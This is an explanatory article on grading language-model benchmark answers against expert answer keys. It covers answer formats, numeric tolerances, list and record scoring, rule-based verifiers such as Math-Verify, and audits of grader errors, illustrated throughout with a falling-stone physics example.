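# Grading AI answers against expert answer keys and verifying reasoning

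## What grading against an answer key involves

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. For many benchmarks, an expert writes the correct answer to every question beforehand. These reference answers make up the answer key. A grader, usually a program, compares each reference answer with the model's final answer, which may be a number, a name or a formula. Models generally also write out their reasoning as steps, a derivation, an explanation or sometimes a proof, but this normally doesn't affect the grade.

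### Why the grading is automatic

Answer keys are used mainly because there are too many responses for experts to read. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. If a laboratory runs ten models on it with four attempts per question, it gets 100,000 responses. At five minutes each, a reader would need more than 8,000 hours, or roughly four working years, and would have to know every subject. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also argues that human experts are too slow and too costly for the amount of testing that now goes on. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam therefore required short, easily verified answers and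 did not allow open-ended questions.

Training needs automatic grading even more, since a common method samples many responses to each question and rewards the model for those the grader accepts, without a person checking them. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, points out that evaluation and training use the same grading programs, so a faulty program can distort both published scores and training runs.

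### From question to score

A question graded against an answer key has to specify everything the answer depends on. For example, a question might ask how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres from rest, ignoring air resistance and taking g, the acceleration due to gravity, as 10 m/s². If the question left out the value of g, one careful solver would answer 2 seconds and another, using 9.8 m/s², would answer 2.02 seconds.

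The answer key contains the number 2 and the unit s. The expert derived the answer from h = ½gt², which gives t = √(2h/g) = √4 = 2, and may well have saved the derivation with it, but the grading program doesn't use the derivation.

The test's instructions ask the model for a record with three fields, and the response comes back like this:

```
value: 2.0
unit: seconds
justification: The stone starts from rest, so h = gt²/2.
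               Then t² = 2h/g = 4 and t = 2.
```

The next step is extraction, in which the program reads the first two fields and ignores the third. Labelled fields make this easy. If the model had replied in prose, the program would have had to find the answer among several other numbers, including the 20 and the 10 from the question.

The program then normalises the answer it has extracted, turning 2.0 into 2 and "seconds" into s, and checks whether the result equals the reference answer, perhaps within a small tolerance. Xin describes graders of this type similarly and adds that each step is a design decision that can fail in its own way.

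Comparing a response with the expert's answer replaces the harder task of checking whether the response is correct, and Chandak and colleagues set out the difference formally. A question has a set of correct answers, and a response is right if it belongs to that set. For the stone, the set includes 2 s, 2.0 seconds, 2000 ms, √4 s and any number of other expressions, so nobody can list them all. The grader instead tests whether the response is equivalent to the one correct answer that the expert recorded. Both tests give the same result for the stone, because all the correct answers are equivalent to each other. They can give different results for "name a prime number greater than 10", where 13 is right but isn't equivalent to a reference answer of 11.

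The comparison produces a verdict, accept or reject, unless the program crashes on an odd input or runs out of time. Xin counts these cases separately from rejections, which seems right. Counting a crash as a rejection penalizes the model for a fault in the software, while dropping the question leaves a score based on fewer questions than it appears to be.

The score is the share of responses that the grader accepts. When a model attempts each question several times, testers may average over the attempts or count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that answers a question correctly in three of four attempts scores 75% on it by the first method and 100% by the second.

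Humanity's Last Exam follows the same sequence but replaces the comparing program with a language model. The model under test returns an explanation, an answer and its stated confidence. The grading model receives all of this but is instructed to extract the final answer, consider only whether it matches the key, and not try to solve the problem.

### When the verdict is wrong

Suppose the program that grades the stone question compares the numbers as written and, for the unit, checks only that the letter s appears somewhere. If a model answers 2000 ms, which equals the 2 s in the answer key, the program rejects it because 2000 is not 2. This is a false rejection, which most papers call a false negative. If another model answers 2 ms, which is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the same checks accept it. This is a false acceptance, or false positive.

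Two rates measure a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If 80 of 100 answers are right and the grader accepts 72 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. If it rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers, its specificity is 75%. It has then accepted 72 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so it reports a score of 77% when the true score is 80%.

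Neither sensitivity nor specificity is much use without the other. A grader that accepts every answer, the extreme case given in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, and every model scores 100%. An accurate score also doesn't prove that the grader is accurate. If the grader in the example had rejected only 12 of the 20 wrong answers, it would have accepted 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The total of 80 would have matched the true figure exactly, even though 16 of the grader's verdicts were wrong.

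The terms can confuse readers who move between papers. When the task is to find mistakes in reasoning, sensitivity means the share of flawed arguments that the checker flags. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) uses it in that sense.

### Whose error is it?

A rejected response looks like a failure of the model, and on a results page it counts as one. It may be nothing of the kind. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, sort apparent failures by their source, and their scheme carries over directly to the stone:

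- Model error: the model forgets the square root and answers 4 s.
- Grader error: the model answers 2000 ms and the program fails to convert the unit.
- Key error: the expert forgot the square root and recorded 4 s, so the program rejects a correct 2 s.

Ansari and colleagues call the last kind a benchmark error, which covers faulty questions as well as faulty reference answers. A stone question that omitted the height would be one example. Another would be a question with an unstated convention, if the answer depends on the convention and a solver could not infer it from the wording.

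The auditors always check the question and the reference answer first, and judge the model's answer only if both are sound. This order is sensible because nobody can fairly mark a response to a broken question. But each case gets only one label, so a case with a faulty key is counted as a key error even if the model's answer was also wrong.

Errors in the answer key can cause graders to accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones. If the expert and the model both forgot to take the square root, both give the wrong answer 4 and the response passes. An audit that examines only rejected responses will miss this case.

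### The answer and the argument

So far, "right" has meant that the final answer is right. The written reasoning can be sound or unsound more or less independently of the answer, so there are four possible combinations. Each entry below is a possible response to the stone question.

| | Written reasoning sound | Written reasoning unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answer right** | Uses t = √(2h/g), gets 2, reports 2 s | Uses t = h/g, gets 2, reports 2 s |
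| **Final answer wrong** | Finds the time of 2 s, goes on to the impact speed, reports 20 m/s | Uses t = 2h/g, gets 4, reports 4 s |

An answer key can separate correct answers from incorrect ones, as far as the grader's own errors allow, but it can't show whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound. For example, the formula t = h/g can't be right for the time an object takes to fall, because dividing metres by metres per second squared gives seconds squared. But with h = 20 and g = 10 it gives 2, and a program that checks only the final answer will mark "2 s" correct. If one model gives 78 sound solutions in a hundred and 2 that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and another gives 50 and 30, both score 80%.

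A response can fall in the top right cell through this kind of coincidence. Yeadon and colleagues add that the model may have memorised the item, guessed well, or made an error whose effect later cancelled out. Accepting such a response is right if the test targets the correct answer, but Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers* that it is a false acceptance if the target is valid reasoning. Most tests target the answer, and a grader with perfect sensitivity and specificity by that standard still passes every response in the cell.

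A valid argument from true premises cannot end in a false conclusion, so a response lands in the bottom left cell only when it reports a different answer from the one its argument established. The model may have copied the result wrongly into the answer field, or answered a slightly different question. Ansari and colleagues describe a case in which a model correctly found three symmetry factors, numbers that arise in a calculation in particle physics, but reported the sum of their reciprocals when the correct answer was the sum of the factors. A strict reader could count reporting the wrong quantity as a false claim about the problem, which would leave the cell almost empty. A sound response that the grader rejects because the key is wrong belongs in the top left cell, since its final answer is right.

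The line between the columns also needs a definition. Yeadon and colleagues look for the first false step, which is the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the model's own earlier reasoning. Their rule doesn't count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, nor making a plausible claim without full justification. A stricter marker, such as one who grades proofs, might well penalise the missing justification.

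A response can also contain a false step that doesn't affect the result. For example, a response might use the right formula throughout but mention that a heavier stone would land sooner. That is false when there is no air resistance, but the calculation doesn't depend on it. The error in t = h/g is different because, without that formula, the response has no argument for its answer. Counting responses with only irrelevant errors as unsound raises the total, so readers need to know whether a count includes them.

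Soundness in either sense is a property of the text. A model can write a valid derivation that played little part in how it produced the answer, and reading the derivation cannot show whether this happened.

### What a short answer buys

A computer can compare two short answers in a fraction of a second, and the person running it needs no knowledge of physics. The result is a single accept or reject for each response. A correct answer is better evidence of correct reasoning when it is hard to reach any other way, and the stone question is weak in this respect. Had the stone fallen 45 metres, the right formula would have given 3 seconds and the wrong one 4.5, so the key would have caught the mistake. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam encouraged similar changes, asking contributors to alter a question's parameters, such as the number of answer choices, when models answered it correctly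 with faulty reasoning. Such changes make lucky answers rarer but don't show which accepted answers are lucky.

Reading the justification shows whether the argument holds and, if it doesn't, where it broke, but the reader has to be able to follow it. For the question about the stone, a secondary-school physics teacher could do this in perhaps half a minute per response. For a question that only a few specialists could have written, the reader has to be one of those specialists or someone with similar expertise, and must check every line, because a correct final answer can follow a false step. Another language model can do the reading for much less money, but someone then has to check whether that model can follow the argument. If the justification is a formal proof in a language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so an expert doesn't need to follow each line. The stone's justification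 is ordinary prose, though, so someone would first have to translate it.

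## Choosing an answer format and writing the key

The format of an answer affects what a question measures and how hard the answer is to grade. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found multiple choice in 40% of them, answers of a few words in 38.5%, and structured formats such as records with named fields in 21%, with some benchmarks using more than one format. About four in five used exact matching for at least part of the score, so a small decision about the form of an answer can change many verdicts.

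The table lists seven formats, roughly from the least freedom for the model to the most. The examples are mostly about the falling stone.

| Format | Example answer | What the question or key has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | B, from 1 s, 2 s, 4 s and 20 s | The options, only one of them right; whether "B", "2 s" or both count as a reply |
| Number | 2 s | Unit, constants such as g, rounding, tolerance |
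| Mathematical expression | √(2h/g) | Names and ranges of the symbols, permitted functions, whether a decimal counts |
| Set or list | 1 s and 2 s, the times at which a ball thrown up at 15 m/s is 10 m high | Whether order and repeats matter, what counts as one item, credit for an incomplete list |
| Record with named fields | time: 2 s; impact speed: 20 m/s | Field names and types, a comparison rule for each field, how the fields combine into a score |
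| Code object | A function that takes h and g and returns the time | Inputs, type of output, time limit, test cases |
| Phrase | "air resistance", for what slows a real stone | Level of detail, accepted alternatives such as "drag" |

### What multiple choice measures

A model that can see the options only has to pick the right answer, not produce it. To test how far picking alone could get a model, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's own training set, or on half of the test if there wasn't one, and scored it on items it hadn't been trained on. It got 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question. It got 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten.

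Random guessing would score 50% on TruthfulQA v2, 25% on MMLU and 10% on MMLU-Pro. If we assume that the classifier either recognises the right option or guesses at random, the share it recognises is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is its score and c is chance. This share is 66% for TruthfulQA v2, 19% for MMLU and 34% for MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro, the harder benchmark, therefore leaks more than MMLU, even though its extra options make random guessing less useful. A likely reason is that a language model wrote those extra wrong options. Chandak and colleagues saw the same pattern in other tests with machine-written options.

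These scores show that right options differ from wrong ones in ways unrelated to the question. They are a lower limit, since a better classifier might find more differences. They don't show that a model relies on such cues when it sees both the question and the options. Qwen3-4B got only 23% on the MMLU-Pro options alone when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without the extra training. Subtracting 34 points from every model's MMLU-Pro score would therefore be a mistake.

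Some benchmarks do better on this kind of check. In *VIRA-Bench* (2026), which asks about videos of online tutoring, models that saw the question and options but no video scored 29–30%, close to chance, compared with 56–60% with the full input. This suggests that the questions and options contain few cues to the answer, although prompting a model is a weaker test than training one to look for such cues.

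More direct evidence comes from asking the same questions in two formats. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 atmospheric science problems, once with four options and once with the options hidden, so that the model had to write a program to compute the answer. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% with options and 49.6% without. Correcting the first score for guessing, with the formula above, lowers it to 73.5%. Widening the tolerance on computed answers from 5% to 20% raises the second to 53.0%, which still leaves a gap of 20.5 points. Across six models the gap was 20–39 points, or 12–27 after the researchers removed problems with defective keys.

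Part of the gap arises because models often computed a wrong value and then chose the nearest option, sometimes remarking in their responses that their own value wasn't on the list. Having to write code may also account for some of the gap for the weakest models, but Ran and colleagues found on their own benchmark that capable models' answers in code and in prose scored within about three points of each other.

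It is less clear whether the format changes how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that accuracy on news questions fell from 86.9% to about 70% without answer options, while the comparison between models stayed much the same. However, Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. I would not assume that a ranking holds in a different format without checking it.

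Answer options can also lower a model's score. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six clinical cases, with and without options, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed. Ten went from a fail with options to a pass without them, and six went the other way. The sample is small, and six of the ten came from a single case. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made "something else" the correct option on 300 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of them but selected the right option on only 17%.

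Deleting the options from an existing test doesn't solve the problem, because many questions depend on them. "Which of these is a noble gas?", for example, has several correct answers without the list. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single answer, they lost more than half. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes keeping multiple choice but having the model choose from a pool of answers to many questions. Cues that an answer is correct regardless of the question should help less there, since the pool is full of correct answers to other questions.

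### Numbers and expressions

If the answer is a number, the question has to specify its unit and format. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) had four models extract 22 fields from each of 91 papers and compared the results with a key that experts had agreed on. For one field, each paper's main performance result, all four models scored 0% by exact match but 89–98% when graded by meaning. The models' answers differed from the key in whether they used decimals or percentages, and in whether they gave one value or several. An instruction such as "one percentage, for the main test set" would probably have made many of those answers match.

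The right tolerance depends on the kind of number being graded. A tolerance of 5% around 2 s accepts anything from 1.9 to 2.1 s, which is reasonable for the stone problem because a solver who used g = 9.8 would get 2.02 s. The same 5% would be too loose for a count, since it would accept 95 when the right answer is 100. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) presents a benchmark of research-level physics problems for which physicists specify the error tolerances.

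When the answer is an expression, the key also has to rule out answers that are equal to the right one but useless. For example, if a question asks for the value of an integral, the integral itself is equal to the answer. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) therefore accepts only finite combinations of permitted operations and forbids infinite series, limits, implicit definitions and numerical approximations. The ranges of the symbols matter too, because √(h²) equals h only if h can't be negative.

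### Scoring lists

Suppose the key lists A, B, C and D, and the model returns A, B, C and E. Exact match gives 0, although three of the four returned items are correct. Precision and recall give partial credit. Precision is the share of returned items that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's items that the model returned. Both are 0.75 here. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is also 0.75. The three figures are equal only because the two lists have the same length.

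| Response | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, E | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A, B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Recall alone would give full marks to the last response, which includes everything the model could think of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) warns of this problem with graders that only check whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the response. F1 penalises the extra items, but it gives the same score to a model that leaves out half the correct items and one that lists them all plus an equal number of invented ones. For a list of a patient's allergies, those are very different mistakes, so precision and recall should be reported separately.

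"Partial credit" is ambiguous unless the formula is stated. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) gives 0.50 to a response that finds one of two items and adds nothing false, where F1 would give 0.67. It also gives full marks when both the key and the response are empty. That case needs a rule set in advance, because precision and recall would both be zero divided by zero.

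Another decision is whether the order of a list matters. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compares lists position by position, so the right values in the wrong order score nothing. This makes sense for the lines of a receipt but not for a set of symptoms. It also penalizes omissions heavily, since a response of B, C, D contains three of the four items in the example but matches none of the positions.

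### Scoring records

The fields of a record usually need different rules. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in records from 35 PDF documents, using a key that took human annotators 68 hours to prepare. The file that defines each field also gives its comparison rule, such as an exact match for an identifier, a tolerance for an amount of money, or equivalence in meaning for a name. The grader also distinguishes a field that the model left out from one that it marked as empty. If the model supplies a value where the document contains none, that invented value may do more damage than a gap.

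The strictest way to combine fields is to require every field to be correct. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) does this for 142 questions on Australian clinical rules. This makes guessing less likely to succeed, because the chances multiply. Random guesses on two yes/no fields and one four-option field would all be right only about 6% of the time (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4). But a model that gets each of four independent fields right 90% of the time would get all four right only 66% of the time.

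When every field must match, a difference in wording can also fail a correct answer. One of Epstein's keys was "entire_limb", and the grader rejected "the entire limb". Epstein replaced eleven such free-text keys with closed lists of options. For the last nine converted, the number of cases in which a model failed even when given the text of the rule fell from 107 to 16. Some of that drop may have occurred because recognising an answer is easier than writing one, and the data can't separate this effect from that of removing wording mismatches. A grader that ignored case, underscores, dashes and articles would have accepted only 25 of the 107 answers, because most of the others were paraphrases.

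The alternative is a weighted average. Each field gets a score s between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The record's score is the sum of w × s. In *Benchy* (2026), a field can have a weight of zero, so the program checks that the field is there but doesn't count it in the score. That would suit the justification field in the stone record.

Weighting fields separately can give credit to wrong answers when the fields depend on each other. If the stone's value and unit each carry half the marks, the wrong answer "2 ms" scores 0.5. The value and unit should count as one item. *From Numbers to Judgment* (2026), a study of models that analyse property companies, uses this kind of joint rule for judgments that include a threshold and its unit.

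Credit for similar spelling carries a comparable risk. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) gives a wrong string partial credit according to how few letters would have to change. This allows for typing errors, but it would also give credit for "hypotension" where the key has "hypertension", the opposite condition. I would not use this rule for medical terms, identifiers or dates.

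### When format and content come apart

A record can follow the required format and still contain wrong values. On the 5,000 text records that Singh and colleagues used, GPT-5.4, a strong model in early 2026, followed the format 99.97% of the time, but only 49% of its records were right in every field. A benchmark that checks only whether the output is valid would have missed nearly all of the incorrect records.

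The reverse case is harder to score. Ferguson and colleagues give zero for every field if the output doesn't parse or doesn't fit the required structure. Six models passed 4.6% of fields by that rule, and 72.9% when only valid outputs were counted. Both figures are poor estimates of how well the models read documents. Company financial reports, whose records had 369 fields each, made up 84% of the fields in the first figure, and no model produced a valid record for any of them. The second figure leaves out the documents the models found hardest.

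Many of the 103 invalid outputs had small defects, and 31 failed because of a stray comma before a closing bracket. A score of zero is fair if the output goes straight into software that would reject it. If the test is meant to measure what the model knows, it makes more sense to repair the comma or let the model try again. *Measuring what Matters* recommends allowing retries and testing formatting skill separately. In either case, the results should include the share of valid outputs next to the accuracy.

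Model providers offer modes meant to force valid output, but these don't always help. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their test with these modes, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, mainly because the providers' systems rejected some of the more complex record definitions.

### Answers as code

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems written by mathematicians, uses code as its answer format. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains, the model can reason and run Python before it submits a function named answer(). The function takes no inputs, prints nothing and returns an object of a type stated in the problem, often an integer or a symbolic expression. It may run for up to 30 seconds. A correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If the question were how many prime numbers there are below a million, which is far too easy for FrontierMath,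 a submission could look like this:

```
def answer():
    from sympy import primepi
    return int(primepi(10**6))
```

The function returns 78,498, and the grader compares that value with the key. The same method works for a polynomial or a matrix, which would be awkward to compare as text.

This format also makes guessing less likely to succeed. If the 295 problems in FrontierMath's main set had four options each, random guessing would score about 74 points. If every answer were equally likely to be any whole number up to a million, it would score about 0.0003. In practice, many mathematical questions have the answer 0, 1 or 2, so the number of plausible answers matters more than the number of possible ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) accounts for this in its scale of how guessable a test is, which treats a pass rate of 10% or more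 from guessing as at least a moderate problem.

The prime-counting question also shows why a large answer space needs an exact comparison. A well-known approximation, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, which is within 0.2% of the correct count. Exact match rejects it, but a 5% tolerance would accept it, so a model could pass without counting any primes.

The answer can also be code, as in CritPt problems that require a function, which is then run on test cases. The key then consists of inputs and expected outputs, and poorly chosen inputs let wrong functions pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives the example of relu, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns 0 gets full marks.

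*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that accepting only numbers and symbolic objects narrows the range of questions and lets small syntax errors affect the score. A precise format also doesn't protect against a wrong key. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

### Phrases

Letting the model answer with a phrase gives it the most freedom, but the key writer then has the most possible wordings to anticipate. Singh and colleagues use exact matching, which rejects "United States" where the key has "American". The key writer can list alternatives or have a language model compare the answers. Language models agree well with human graders if they are given the reference answer. The question must still specify the level of detail. If it only asks where someone was born, "France" may be true but less specific than the key's "Paris".

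Long answers also need a rule, because a model can surround the right phrase with several others. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) has a language model rate how well the answer agrees with the reference, from 0 to 1, and how much of it is irrelevant. The score is the first rating multiplied by one minus half the second. An answer that agrees fully but is half irrelevant would score 0.75.

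### Writing the question and its answer

Before a question goes into a test, its author should be able to confirm the following:

- Only one answer is defensible, apart from different ways of writing it. If a competent person can argue for another, the question needs changing or the key needs both.
- The question states every assumption that affects the answer, including constants, conventions and, for facts that change, the date.
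- It also states the form of the answer: unit, precision, order, type, and what to return if there is no answer.
- Someone has estimated what a guesser would score, and has checked that the most likely mistakes lead to a different answer.
- The key records where the answer comes from and when that source was current.
- A second expert has solved the question without seeing the answer.

Dates need more care than they usually get. Epstein stored a link, an access date and a supporting quotation for each answer, and a program checked that the quotation was still on the page. But one key came from a 2017 review that the national guideline had superseded in 2020, which this kind of check can't detect. The grader therefore marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule.

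Answers from existing records need the same scrutiny, even if professionals entered them. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared a model's output with routine hospital data and found that specific values differed in 8.6% of cases. A manual review then found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong.

Ansari and colleagues had the second expert outline an approach to the problem before reading the reference solution, then check the question, the solution and the final answer. This procedure would work just as well before publication. Outlining first makes the reviewer less likely to accept a wrong derivation because it looks plausible. Solving the whole problem is a stronger check, because it can catch algebra mistakes that an outline would miss, but it may take days for a research-level question.

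Where a textbook gave no answer, Ran and colleagues used a less laborious substitute. They accepted a value if three leading models derived it independently, then had people verify it. The human check matters because models may have learned the same mistake, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

When the second expert gets a different answer, the author has to find out why before choosing between the two answers. For the stone, 4 s would mean that someone forgot the square root, and 2.02 s would mean that the question didn't give the value of g.

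## Extracting the answer and comparing it by rule

Once the key is ready, a program called a rule-based verifier finds the answer in each response and checks whether it equals the reference answer. The program uses almost no compute and rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many right ones, sometimes over a difference as small as a full stop.

### The steps in order

Most models write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\frac{1}{2}` prints as ½ and `\boxed{2}` prints a 2 in a box. A grader therefore has to read LaTeX as well as plain text. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source grader, works roughly like this:

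1. It runs a list of search patterns over the response, from the most specific (such as a box) to the least specific. If a pattern matches in several places, it tries the last match first.
2. It strips spaces, full stops, font commands and units from the match, and repairs common slips such as `\frac13` for ⅓.
3. It converts the result into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. If the conversion fails, it tries the next match.
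4. It compares the two answers as strings, and accepts the response if they are identical or differ only in the order of terms, as a + b and b + a do.
5. If both answers are numbers, it accepts the response when they agree to a set precision.
6. It subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies, and accepts the response if the difference is zero.
7. If a comparison fails to run or takes too long, it stops that comparison and may try another method. If nothing establishes a match, it rejects the response.

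Sets, intervals and matrices have rules of their own, such as comparing element by element. Simpler graders leave out several of these steps.

Suppose the key for the falling stone is √(2h/g) and a model answers √2·√h/√g. The strings differ and there are no numerical values to compare, but the program can subtract one expression from the other and simplify the result to zero, as long as it is told that h and g are positive.

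The order in which the program receives the two answers can also change the grade. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2 and the response is the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify accepts the response. If the two are swapped, it rejects the response by default. Hugging Face chose this default because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise get the point by copying the inequality from the question.

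### Finding the answer in the response

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a public ranking of open models that relied on a fragile method of extracting answers. The ranking included 1,324 hard mathematics problems, and its grader looked for one fixed closing sentence. A model that wrote "So it's" before its answer, or put the answer in a box, usually received no credit.

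When Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models with Math-Verify, the models were credited with 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Some of the gain came from the steps after extraction, since the old grader also couldn't parse matrices or match ⅓ with 0.333333. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

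Any search pattern can extract the wrong answer from free prose or miss the answer. A grader that takes the last number in "the stone takes 2 s to fall 20 m" will extract 20, even if the question asked for the time. Math-Verify's LaTeX mode finds nothing unless the formula is between markers such as dollar signs or inside a box. Hugging Face recommends telling the model to box its answer and setting the grader to look for a boxed answer first.

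### Comparing numbers and expressions

Let r be the reference answer and x the response. A grader can allow a fixed gap between them, called an absolute tolerance a, or a gap proportional to the reference, called a relative tolerance ρ:

- Absolute: |x − r| ≤ a
- Relative: |x − r| ≤ ρ × |r|

A relative tolerance allows no gap when the reference is 0, so a response of 10⁻¹⁵ left over from a computer's rounding would fail. An absolute tolerance can be too loose for very small numbers. Planck's constant is about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ in SI units, so with a = 10⁻⁸ the grader would accept 0 for it. Accepting a response that meets either condition solves the first problem but not the second.

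Default precision settings differ widely. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, which runs Math-Verify with its own settings, rounds decimals to six places. If the correct answer is ⅓, a response of 0.333333 has an absolute error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a relative error of 10⁻⁶. Both errors exceed the tolerances in *(Math) Evalution*, but the response exactly matches ⅓ rounded to six places.

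A loose relative tolerance lets a grader accept wrong answers when the reference is a large whole number. At ρ = 0.0001, a reference of 10,000 allows a gap of 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, so the grader accepts 10,001. A reference of 9,999 allows a gap of only 0.9999, so the grader rejects 10,000. Xin tested a grader with this tolerance on 1,287 references, using answers that were off by one. The grader accepted none of these answers when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more.

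The overall false acceptance rate was 16.0% because 206 of the 1,287 references were large enough for the tolerance to let a wrong answer through. The same grader would make no such mistakes on a test whose answers are all below 10,000. If the correct answer were the number of primes below a million (78,498), the grader would accept any of 15 whole numbers, so even a tolerance this small is too loose for a count.

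Symbolic comparison also has limits, because no algorithm can decide for every expression whether it equals zero, so simplification may stop too early or run for a very long time. Xin limited each comparison to five seconds, and CAMEL-AI's default limit is 30. The result can also depend on the assumptions set for the symbols. Treating every symbol as positive speeds up simplification, but it also turns √(x²) into x and makes the program accept x when the reference is |x|.

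### Xin's audit of four graders

To measure a grader's mistakes, someone normally has to decide which responses are right. In September 2026 Xin avoided this by rewriting the reference answers. Adding a full stop to ½ or putting it on a new line doesn't change its value, so a grader that rejects the rewritten answer has made a false rejection. Rewrites that change the value, such as adding 1, test for false acceptances.

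Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers. Existing mathematics datasets supplied 2,990 of them, and Xin generated the other 2,000, mainly because those datasets contain few sets and intervals. Four graders returned 307,420 verdicts, with crashes and timeouts counted as separate types of verdict. Two were Math-Verify with different extraction settings. The third was a program from the DeepSeek-Math project that cleans up two strings and compares them. The fourth was a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then a symbolic one.

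The table covers only rewrites that keep the meaning, and only the kinds that each grader claims to handle.

| Grader | Rewrites | Accepted | Returned a verdict | Accepted, where it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

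The string comparison ranks first partly because it is meant to handle fewer kinds of rewrite. It rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4 for ½, but the table doesn't count these rejections against it. By Xin's own counts, including all 31,266 rewrites lowers its score to about 87%, level with the cascade, and lowers Math-Verify with plain expressions to about 42%. The graders do differ, but the order at the top depends on what a grader is expected to do. It also depends on whether the generated references are included. Without them, the cascade leads with 88.3%, and the string comparison has 87.8%.

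The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them because it couldn't parse them. Xin contrasts this with the string comparison, which always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected some correct rewrites. However, the published counts imply that both programs failed on nearly the same rewrites, those with unfamiliar notation. The string comparison rejected nearly all of the roughly 4,000 rewrites that the cascade couldn't judge, but only 0.4% of the rest.

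If a grader records an error as a rejection, the tester can't distinguish it from a wrong answer, and so won't know to fix the problem or send the case to a person or another grader. Recording errors as rejections also makes a grader look better than it is on wrong answers, since a program that crashed on every input would have a false acceptance rate of zero.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures with LaTeX extraction and 74.1% with plain expressions. Xin concludes that untidy strings cause most of the failures, rather than difficult mathematics, and that many would be easy to fix. The second conclusion seems right, but the 93.0% depends on the mix of rewrites, about half of which (15,704 of 31,266) changed whitespace or punctuation. The grader rejected 37.2% of those and a similar share, 37.5%, of the 634 rewritten sets, so a test with many sets in its answer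 key would have a different main cause of failure. Xin also notes that real models don't produce these variants at equal rates, so the percentages can't be used to predict how much a model's score would change.

The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 pairs. A careful user might choose neither. Xin describes LaTeX extraction as the library's default, but Hugging Face says the default is to use both kinds of extraction together, and recommends this for model responses. The disagreement shows how much one line of configuration can change the results, but it doesn't measure Math-Verify's usual error rate.

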